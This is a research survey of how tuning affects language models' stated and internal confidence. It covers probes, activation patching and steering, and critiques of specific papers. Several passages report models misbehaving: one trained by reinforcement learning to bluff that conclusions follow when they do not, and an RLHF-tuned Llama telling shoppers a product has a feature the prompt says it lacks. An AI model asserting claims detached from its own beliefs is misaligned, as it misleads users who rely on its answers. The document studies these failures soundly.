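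For Llama, the maps for the base and fully tuned models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. This probably overstates their similarity, because Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

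A truthfulness direction can be computed as a model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. Applied to the fully tuned Llama's activations, a probe built from the base model's direction classified statements with 81% to 99% accuracy on six datasets, within four percentage points of a probe built from the tuned model itself.

Adding or subtracting the direction could also flip the tuned model's verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The base model's direction did this about as well as the tuned model's own.

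A comparison with refusals suggests that this method can detect changes caused by tuning. The tuned Llama refused every harmless request when Du and colleagues added its own refusal direction, but only 8% of them when they added the base model's.

Finally, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which have large weights but little direct effect on which token ranks highest. These neurons act through the network's final normalisation step, scaling the logits up or down much like a temperature. Base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, and the shared ones had very similar weights. This suggests that tuning doesn't make models overconfident by changing these neurons' weights. However, the neurons could still respond more strongly or weakly after tuning, which a comparison of weights wouldn't reveal.

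These results make a wholesale loss of factual representations unlikely. But a model could keep its ability to judge whether simple statements are true and still lose some of its ability to estimate whether its own answers to obscure questions are right.

### A probe that survives training to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) applied a probe to a 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, and it received partial credit for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. Under some settings, it learned to make this claim almost every time, including when the claim was false.

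Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe trained before the reinforcement learning, and it could still recover the correct verdict from the activations afterwards. Because they didn't retrain the probe, it couldn't have learned a new signal from labels on the changed model. This is good evidence that training can change a model's answer without removing the information about the correct one. However, they tested only one logical task, and the probe measured the truth of a conclusion rather than graded confidence.

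*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training that improves stated confidence largely preserved the similarities between the model's activations on different examples, and sharpened an existing structure related to confidence. Training the model to write a special marker when uncertain changed the later layers much more. Overall similarity is a coarse measure, because a small but important direction in the activations can change without affecting it much.

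### The same probe on base and tuned models

The most informative experiment would be to train the same kind of probe on a base model and its tuned version, using the same questions, and compare the probes' AUROC.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* reports that probes were less accurate on models given only one of the two usual stages of reasoning training than on the same models before that training. Probe accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 53.9% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, both trained with reinforcement learning alone.

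These figures can't support the conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA. This would happen if the probe labelled every answer as right, or if someone copied the wrong numbers into the table. If MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers 15.5% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer as wrong would be 84.5% accurate without using the activations.

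In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to predict correctness from the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions per model. AUROC was higher for the instruct model than for the base model at every size they compared, by 0.08 on average. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 for instruct models and from 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama base models.

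The test probably puts base models at a disadvantage, which weakens this apparent evidence against the loss explanation. Given the same prompt, base models often begin with filler instead of an answer, so the last activation before the reply may have little to do with their eventual choice. Reading the activation one token later raised AUROC by 0.030 for base models and only 0.005 for instruct models, which would narrow the gap to about 0.055. If a base model also picks letters partly at random, no probe can predict which of its guesses will be right. A fairer test might raise the base models' AUROC, possibly above that of the tuned models.

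Yeom and colleagues found an even larger gap in the outputs, where AUROC was 0.974 to 0.999 for instruct models and 0.558 to 0.748 for base models. But they scored answers by the probability of the correct option, which requires the answer key. When a model chooses its most probable option, this probability is high if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong, so an AUROC near 1 is almost guaranteed. The gap reflects differences in how consistently the models follow the answer format more than differences in their uncertainty.

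Sarfati and colleagues compared probes at two stages of post-training on competition mathematics problems. A probe on the original Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of 0.894, and one on a version with further reinforcement learning had 0.929. A drop was unlikely because the original was already a tuned chat model and the further training rewarded accurate confidence. Sarfati and colleagues also warn that the probe's training questions overlap with those used in the reinforcement learning, and that the result doesn't establish that the representations survive training unchanged.

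A fairer comparison would give both models the same question and proposed answer, and train a probe on each model to predict whether that answer is right. Differences in format and accuracy would no longer affect the labels. A probe on an unrelated model would show how much of the signal is question difficulty, as in Kadavath and colleagues' exchange between models A and B. The linear map in Tan and colleagues' BaseCal comes close to this design because it uses the same text for both models, but it was trained to reproduce the base model's states, not to predict correctness.

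## How the stated number is computed inside the model

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn what determines the confidence a model states, researchers therefore have to change its activations while it runs and see whether the stated confidence changes. The main experiments of this kind all used tuned models, so they are better evidence of how a tuned model arrives at "95%" than of what tuning changed.

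### Steering, patching and ablation

In these networks, every token has its own list of activations, which each layer updates. Attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks then process each token separately. An intervention changes the activations at one token and one layer, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

Steering, which Miao and Ungar used in their experiments, adds a direction to the model's activations. If adding a "high confidence" direction at a token raises the stated number, the model can use a confidence signal from that token.

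Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in the answer "Ngerulmud", and the number drops to 5% when a researcher scrambles the answer in the prompt. The researcher then runs the scrambled prompt again with a single activation restored from the original run. If the number rises back towards 90%, that activation carries enough information to restore at least part of the confidence.

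Ablation removes information, usually by replacing an activation with its average over many questions. A change in the output shows that the network was using the removed information, but an unchanged output is harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Confidence before the request

A model might work out its confidence only when asked to state it, or it might evaluate the answer while processing it, store the result and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these the just-in-time and cached retrieval hypotheses. They tested both mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a tuned model with 62 layers.

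The prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the short answer Gemma had given earlier, and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". Gemma's ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried information about whether its answers were correct, which made their computation worth tracing.

The line break after the answer is the critical token because attention runs only backwards, so the activations there can't depend on the instructions that follow. If they already contain a usable confidence signal, the model formed it before reading those instructions. The table shows the results at four tokens.

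| Token | Steering | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Line break after the answer | Strong effect, layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, layer 25 | Partial disruption, layer 25 |
| Token after the line break | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon | Strong effect, layers 30–35 | Near-complete recovery, after layer 30 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |

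Kumaran and colleagues computed the steering direction by subtracting the average activation on 25 low-confidence answers from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction can't just represent right versus wrong. In the patching experiment, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered Gemma's rating to the lowest phrase. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the network converts the activations there directly into the rating.

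Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break carries information about confidence itself or only the content of the answer, from which later layers compute confidence. They swapped line-break activations between questions. When a question with a high rating received the activation from one with a low rating, Gemma's confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings changed it much less, so the activation must carry something about confidence itself.

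They also blocked attention between particular tokens to find the route the information takes. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, so the model doesn't evaluate the answer afresh at the colon. In a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, but in layers 22 to 28. The information seems to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

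With the long prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could pass through the hundred or more tokens in between. Blocking every later token's access to the last token of the answer changed half of the ratings. When only the line break kept its access, just 20% changed, so the line break can relay much of the necessary information to the later tokens.

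This is good evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer before it receives the rating instructions, but weaker evidence that it does so automatically in ordinary use, because the prompt opened by mentioning an answer the model had given before, which might have prompted an evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main route to the stated number, but not the only one. The interventions had only partial effects, but each changed only one layer or a band of layers, so the share due to cached retrieval remains uncertain.

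The swaps and patching gave similar results in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But ablating the line break had no effect in Magistral. Information about confidence built up over the written reasoning and was about as strong at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break, so the model could use the information from that token when processing the final colon.

### What the stored signal is about

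To test how well token probabilities predict stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The 38% was measured at layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break had most effect, so the model may not use all of that information. Still, the gap is large, and the lack of any effect at the colon before the answer also suggests that stated confidence is not just a readout of token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

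A richer signal is not necessarily more accurate. Average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

Some of the extra information concerns whether the model will reject its own answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its TriviaQA answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe at the line break was better still (at least 0.89). The probe also weakly predicted whether a second attempt would succeed (0.61), while the model's stated confidence and verdicts did not.

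In the same study, when the answer was scrambled, restoring the line break recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Ablating only the line break made no difference, apparently because the answer's last token carried much of the same information.

But predicting the model's verdict is different from predicting the truth, and Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured both. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, the stated ratings always predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For the probabilities of the answer letters, the difference was close to zero on average.

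Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran interprets this remainder as a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer. However, the same pattern would appear if the rating and the later decision both relied on the same noisy evaluation, because its random error would affect both but be unrelated to correctness.

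Activations in Gemma 4 31B fit this result. Just after the answer, one probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, as were Miao and Ungar's directions for accuracy and stated confidence. Kumaran also took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the direction for letter probabilities, and found that steering with the rest still changed how often Gemma withheld its answer. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar for this test (cosine similarity of about 0.80).

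In the four models, letter probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings in words. The tuned models therefore had information about correctness that their stated confidence did not fully reflect, as the reporting explanation predicts. Base models also show a gap between the two kinds of confidence, so tuning may not have created it.

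### Components that push the number up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that make stated confidence too high. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

They measured the model's leaning towards high numbers at the last token of the prompt, just before it wrote the rating:

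$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c .$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains six high ratings from 70 to 99, $\mathcal{L}$ contains six low ones from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$. Raising or lowering all logits equally does not change $D$. Unlike the written number, $D$ also varies smoothly, so one can compute its sensitivity to every part of the network.

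For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a second prompt that replaced it with the true answer. If the model had replied "Koror", the second prompt would show "Ngerulmud" as its reply. They kept the questions on which this replacement sharply lowered $D$. On these questions, the model leaned towards high confidence when shown its own wrong answer, and much less so when shown the right one.

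They then estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the difference. For a connection from component $a$ to component $b$, the score is

$$\big(\text{out}_a^{\text{wrong}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\big)\cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial D}{\partial\, \text{in}_b}\bigg|_{x_k}.$$

The first factor is the change in the output of $a$ between the two prompts. The second is the sensitivity of $D$ to the input of $b$, averaged over five points $x_k$ between the two runs. Their product approximates the result of patching each connection, without a separate experiment for each.

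A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. With only 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections intact, each model reproduced about 70% or more of the difference between the two prompts, and this share levelled off above 85% as more connections were kept. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of $D$. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the highest-scoring components were mostly MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35. In Llama, several early blocks scored highly, but ablating them individually had no effect, and the components that mattered were mainly in the second half of the network. Eight of Qwen's top ten components and seven of Llama's were the same on all three datasets.

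A control experiment on Qwen shows that these components respond to whether an answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is true. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's answer with the true answer, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase. For example, when Qwen answered "architect" to a PopQA question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the replacements were "politician", "priest" and "board game". On average, $D$ fell by 8.5 with the true answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase.

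That resembles Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that tuned models are overconfident in their own answers, but the cause may differ. In their experiment, confidence depended on whose turn contained the answer. Here every answer appeared in the model's turn, and confidence was high only for the answer the model had actually given.

### Lower error without better discrimination

Zhao and colleagues next intervened on the top ten components while the models rated all their answers, including the right ones. Ablation replaced each component's output with its average on prompts containing the true answer. Steering subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table lists ECE and then the Brier score, and its steering results are for the strength with the lowest ECE.

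| Model and dataset | No intervention | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 / 0.430 | 0.295 / 0.244 | 0.111 / 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 / 0.495 | 0.018 / 0.161 | 0.020 / 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 / 0.485 | 0.374 / 0.304 | 0.103 / 0.159 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 / 0.453 | 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.088 / 0.199 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 / 0.310 | 0.261 / 0.298 | 0.188 / 0.263 |
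| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 / 0.265 | 0.166 / 0.269 | 0.074 / 0.242 |

These improvements could come entirely from lower average confidence. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores give some indication. On PopQA, Qwen stated 66% confidence on average with an ECE of 0.492, so it was right about 17% of the time. Always stating 17% would give a Brier score of 0.141. The steered model scored 0.130, so its ratings contained some information about individual answers, though not necessarily more than before steering. On MMLU, Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, and its best score was 0.263, which is worse than the 0.234 it would get by always stating 62.5%.

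For Llama on PopQA, ablation gave the lowest ECE, 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. Milder steering gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the mildly steered ratings must have separated right from wrong answers better. Ablation reached its lower ECE partly by discarding useful differences between ratings.

The low calibration errors are also not unusual for a correction that uses correct answers. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Platt scaling, which uses labelled answers to fit a slope and an offset to the stated numbers. Platt scaling had a lower ECE in all four comparisons, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen. The intervention is useful mainly because it shows that these components affect the rating.

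Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, mostly with 3 billion parameters. They found a similar set of components in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where steering reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. They didn't repeat the search on a base model, so their results don't show that tuning created these components. They name that comparison as a next step.

Their choice of questions also limits how far the result applies to stated confidence in general. They searched for components only on questions where the model was confidently wrong and a replacement answer lowered its confidence. On other questions, inserting the true answer raised confidence, and the top ten components were entirely different. So these models may have a separate mechanism that raises confidence somewhat when the answer is true.

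### Assertion as the default in Qwen3 4B

Mazzaccara and colleagues used their stories about hidden objects to study how Qwen3 4B chooses between "is" and "might". They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are trained to approximate each block's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layers 20 to 29, they looked for features that were more active in one kind of story and also pushed the model toward the word that fits that kind.

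When Qwen3 wrote "is", features active in both the certain and the uncertain stories contributed most, and features specific to the certain stories added almost nothing. When it wrote "might" or "could", most of the contribution came from a small group of features specific to uncertainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 asserts by default and expresses doubt only when these features override that default. In the stories where it wrongly expressed certainty, fewer than half of the uncertainty features were active, and those were weaker than usual.

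Interventions support this asymmetry. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features made the model wrongly certain in every story where it had correctly written "might", but suppressing the top 20 certainty features left it correct in every story where the answer was certain. Amplifying the uncertainty features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 stories where the model had wrongly asserted an answer.

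The same features partly controlled whether the model would decline to answer. Tripling their activity changed 30 of 82 wrong answers to "I don't know". But when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, only one of 241 wrong ratings of 5 changed. The model already gave "5" an average probability of 95% in those cases, so the increased activity was too weak to change the rating. An internal signal of doubt can therefore make a model decline to answer without changing the confidence rating it gives.

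In the stories, Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified the features only where they knew the model was wrong, so the corrections don't show how often the same change would add needless doubt to right answers. They also activated the features on 140 questions about whether someone could do something, such as eat soup using a bucket, without selecting for errors. The model became less certain about both probable and improbable actions, but the shift was smaller for the probable ones. The stories also state all the relevant facts, and the uncertainty follows from logic. Features that respond to a missing clue about a pencil may therefore not respond to weak recall of facts about Palau.

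### Comparing the accounts

All three studies found important steps in the middle or later layers, although Mazzaccara and colleagues searched only those layers. The studies also found that a model can produce an answer and still express the wrong degree of confidence, because separate processing determines the confidence it expresses. Zhao and colleagues found that only three of Qwen's top ten components for confidence were also among its top ten for producing the answer.

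The two studies disagree more about what the stated number reflects. Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a push towards high numbers regardless of whether the answer is correct. Much of this difference could come from what they studied. Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, which used the whole confidence scale and gave moderately informative ratings. Zhao and colleagues searched small models for the causes of confident mistakes and looked only at the last token of the prompt, which corresponds to the final colon in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. Both accounts would be right if the model stored an evaluation after the answer and later components shifted it upwards before the number appeared. An experiment could test this by swapping the stored evaluation in a model before and after ablating those components.

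Qwen3's tendency to assert by default would fit such an upward shift, but it concerns the choice between "is" and "might". The features that controlled this choice barely affected the numerical rating, so the wording and the rating may rely on partly different components. Alternatively, the ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to move.

None of the three studies repeats its interventions on a base model. Miao and Ungar's steering vectors from base models also worked in the instruct versions, which suggests that at least part of the mechanism for stating a number exists before tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares base and tuned models for sycophancy. The mechanism behind the agreement was already present in the base model. Tuning left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged, but the ten strongest early attention heads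 that carry a stated opinion had more than twice the effect in the tuned model (0.116 against 0.051). If stated confidence followed the same pattern, tuning would have strengthened an existing tendency towards high numbers without removing the information that could correct it.

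## Whether a tuned model's probabilities still express what it believes

Most of the studies above treat a model's probability of writing an answer as its confidence that the answer is right. A basic objection to doing this for tuned models is that tuning trains them to choose replies rather than predict text.

### Predicting and choosing

When OpenAI published GPT-4's calibration plot in March 2023, some readers took it as a sign that RLHF trains models to lie. Others answered that a helpful model should be expected to produce such a plot. If answer A has an 80% chance of being right and B has 20%, a base model, which predicts what comes next, writes A in 80% of its replies and B in the rest. People who ask a question would rather get A every time, or better still "probably A". Similarly, a student who is 80% sure of A in an exam marks A rather than choosing at random.

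On this view, the tuned model's 100% is how often it takes an action, and its belief may still be 80%, so "miscalibrated" is the wrong word for what tuning does.

A perfect chooser's probabilities would reveal nothing about its doubts. Real tuned models are less extreme, partly because RLHF penalises drift from the reference model. Take a question with two options, a calibrated base model as the reference, and a reward of one point for a right answer. If the model's favourite has a chance $c$ of being right, the RLHF optimum gives it a probability $q$ with

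$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{c}{1-c}\; e^{(2c-1)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% chance becomes a probability of 92%, and an 80% chance becomes 99.94%. Since $q$ always rises with $c$, anyone who knew $\beta$ could work back from 92% to 60%. The probabilities can therefore still show how sure the model is, even though tuning has pushed them toward the likelier answer. This no longer holds when the reward also depends on something else, such as raters' fondness for a familiar name, because $q$ then mixes belief with preference.

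Whatever a tuned model's probabilities represent inside the model, software that sends low-probability answers to a human reviewer uses them as confidence, so miscalibration is still a practical problem. A model also doesn't have to lose calibration to choose well on a plain yes-or-no question, since a developer could reward its probabilities with a proper scoring rule and have the software display the likelier answer. It is therefore fair to call the probabilities people use "miscalibrated", but that doesn't necessarily mean the model's beliefs have become less accurate.

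Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, suspect that the conflict between predicting text and acting is fundamental. To write a long, coherent reply, a model has to be able to predict what it will write later, so it benefits from narrowing its options. They sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. In the RLHF model's replies, the most common run of ten words or tokens appeared in 60 of the 100 on average. When continuing their own text, RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human-written text, the RLHF models spread their probability slightly more widely than base models did. Much of their certainty therefore seems to be about what they themselves will write.

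Li and colleagues also found that RLHF models predicted human text worse than their base models, even after further training on the same kind of text. This is some evidence that the RLHF models lost information, but mostly information about how documents continue. A model could lose information about how news articles are usually phrased and still keep information about which of its answers about Palau are doubtful.

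### Text and the world

Base models' probabilities aren't direct estimates of truth either. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), which argues against using token probabilities as probabilities about the world, defines an ideal language model as one that perfectly matches the distribution of its data. For example, Palau moved its capital from Koror to Ngerulmud, so older documents correctly name Koror. An ideal model that knows the date of the move, but can't tell when the document in front of it was written, will divide its probability between the two cities, even though it is uncertain only about the document's date.

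*Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) tests GPT-4's stated forecasts on 5,000 prediction-market questions. A commenter called Sune suggests that if a model continues a story many times, the share of continuations in which an event happens could be a calibrated forecast, but only if stories in the training data end the way real events do.

Reading a base or tuned model's probabilities as confidence in a fact requires an extra assumption. For base models on exam questions, the assumption is that right answers usually follow such questions in the training text, and the good calibration of base models on these tests supports it. For tuned models, the reading requires knowing what the reward favoured and how strongly, which developers seldom publish. The base model's probabilities are the safer guide to whether an answer is true, although they too are predictions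 about text.

### Claims that no longer follow belief

If tuned models choose what to say, it should be possible to measure how far their claims depart from their beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, attempt this. They take the title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. For each statement they record the model's belief $p$, between 0 and 1, and its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

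$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\,\sqrt{s(1-s)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind claims of "true" and "false", $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of belief, and $s$ is the share of "true" claims. An index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on belief. A consistent liar would have an index near 0, like an honest speaker, but with a negative $r$.

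In the main experiment, the model advises a shopper who is choosing among three products and wants a particular feature. The prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that it doesn't, or leaves this unspecified. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

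| What the prompt says about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model has mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about what the truth is. If they are right, this is a clear case of the reporting explanation.

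However, they measure belief by the probability of the first token when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the feature, and preference tuning distorts token probabilities. If RLHF pushed these probabilities close to 0 or 1, $r$ could fall even though the model's claims still followed an internal assessment that RLHF hadn't changed. If RLHF instead pushed both the multiple-choice answers and the claims towards "present", $r$ could stay high and hide the change. We can't tell from the index which of these happened.

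The index can also rise when a model needs less confidence before it makes a claim. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model claims the feature is present whenever its belief exceeds 60%. It then makes the claim 40% of the time and has an index of 0.15. If the threshold drops to 17%, it makes the claim 83% of the time and the index rises to 0.35, although every claim still depends strictly on belief. Averaged over the three conditions in the table, Llama's positive claims rose from 40% to 83%. A lower threshold could therefore explain a good part of the measured increase, though the comparison is rough because Liang and colleagues computed the index on the original shopping scenarios, before they controlled the feature.

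A more secure result, which requires no measure of belief, is that RLHF weakened the link between the information in the prompt and the model's claims. Cramér's V, which measures this association on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. One could test whether the model still represented the feature correctly by training a probe before RLHF and applying it unchanged afterwards, as Bottman and Oblomkov did for logical proofs. The experiment is also weak evidence about the change from base to tuned models, because the "before" model already replied like an assistant.

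The index values for commercial models are weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987 on scenarios whose prompts all contained unfavourable facts. Beliefs about such facts may hardly vary, in which case the correlation would be close to zero for almost any model. The scores also don't match the published correlations of −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87, so a decimal point is probably misplaced.

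### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Some prompts have no single best answer. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that a model should give heads and tails equal probability after a sentence about a fair coin. They found that even the best models do this poorly, and that the choice, order and frequency of words affect the result.

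In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

Raising the sampling temperature can't fix this. In some tasks the top two logits differed by more than 14, while a 70–30 split requires a difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. The temperature would have to be about 17, but users can't set it above 2.

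Jang and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat p_k - p_k|,$$

where $p_k$ is the requested probability of option $k$ and $\hat p_k$ is how often the model chose it. Always answering A when the target is 70–30 gives 0.30. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.19 for the base model of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the instruct version. For Mistral 7B it rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.20 to 0.54. In the OLMo 2 series it was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of further training tokens but no instruction tuning, sampled slightly better than its base model.

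They also added varying amounts of the weight change from instruction tuning to the base model. The more they added, the worse the model sampled, and at 125% of the change it sampled worse than the released model. According to its developer, the Mistral model had no RLHF, so training other than preference tuning can also make a model choose outputs rather than predict them.

The exam analogy doesn't excuse this failure, because the model was prompted to vary its replies across calls. But training usually scores each reply separately, and "A" is always acceptable on its own. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of samples instead.

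When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, GPT-4o gave answers that were an average distance of 0.03 from the target. Eight ways of asking for one sample per call each gave an average distance of at least 0.43. The researchers say the model still knows the distribution even though it can't act on that knowledge. But the prompt in these tasks had already stated the target, so a good description required little more than repeating it.

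The survey experiment is a better test because the answer wasn't in the prompt. GPT-4o was given 100 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It first answered each question as 100 different people, whose age, sex, party and other traits the prompt described. Separately, it estimated the distribution of answers in a single reply. The direct estimates were closer to the real results, at a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.46 for the simulated people. Matching the simulated people to actual respondents did not reduce their distance. In a smaller set of calls repeated 50 times, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

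A tuned model can thus have information about a distribution that doesn't show in its samples, which is a reason to distrust confidence estimated from sampled answers as a measure of the model's knowledge. But the survey concerns other people's opinions, and a model could estimate these well and still judge its own answers poorly, as the studies of stated confidence suggest many do. Jang and colleagues also didn't compare the tuned models' descriptions with base models' descriptions, so tuning may have made the descriptions somewhat worse.

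### From a reading to a belief

The five readings can give five different numbers for the same answer, and it is unclear what would make one of them the model's real uncertainty. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean literally that it has credences, the philosophers' term for degrees of belief. Many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own to report.

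Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual methods may fail to measure them. A single stated number depends partly on chance, since the model might have written another. Token probabilities apply to words, so using them to measure a credence requires a rule that links those words to a proposition.

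Suppose we ask whether Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.10, "Correct" 0.05, "No" 0.10, "probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Keeling and Street consider rules like these:

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 55% |
| Probability of all affirmative words | 0.55 + 0.10 + 0.05 | 70% |
| Affirmative share of all yes and no words | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) | 88% |

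They reject all three. The first depends on an arbitrary choice among words with the same meaning. The second counts irrelevant words against the proposition. The third leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 70% chance of writing some form of "yes". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

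These objections are stronger against exact values than against rankings. If all three rules rank the Palau answer above an answer about Nauru, we have some reason to say the model is more confident about Palau, even if no rule gives the right percentage. The objections therefore weaken claims about discrimination (AUROC) less than claims about calibration.

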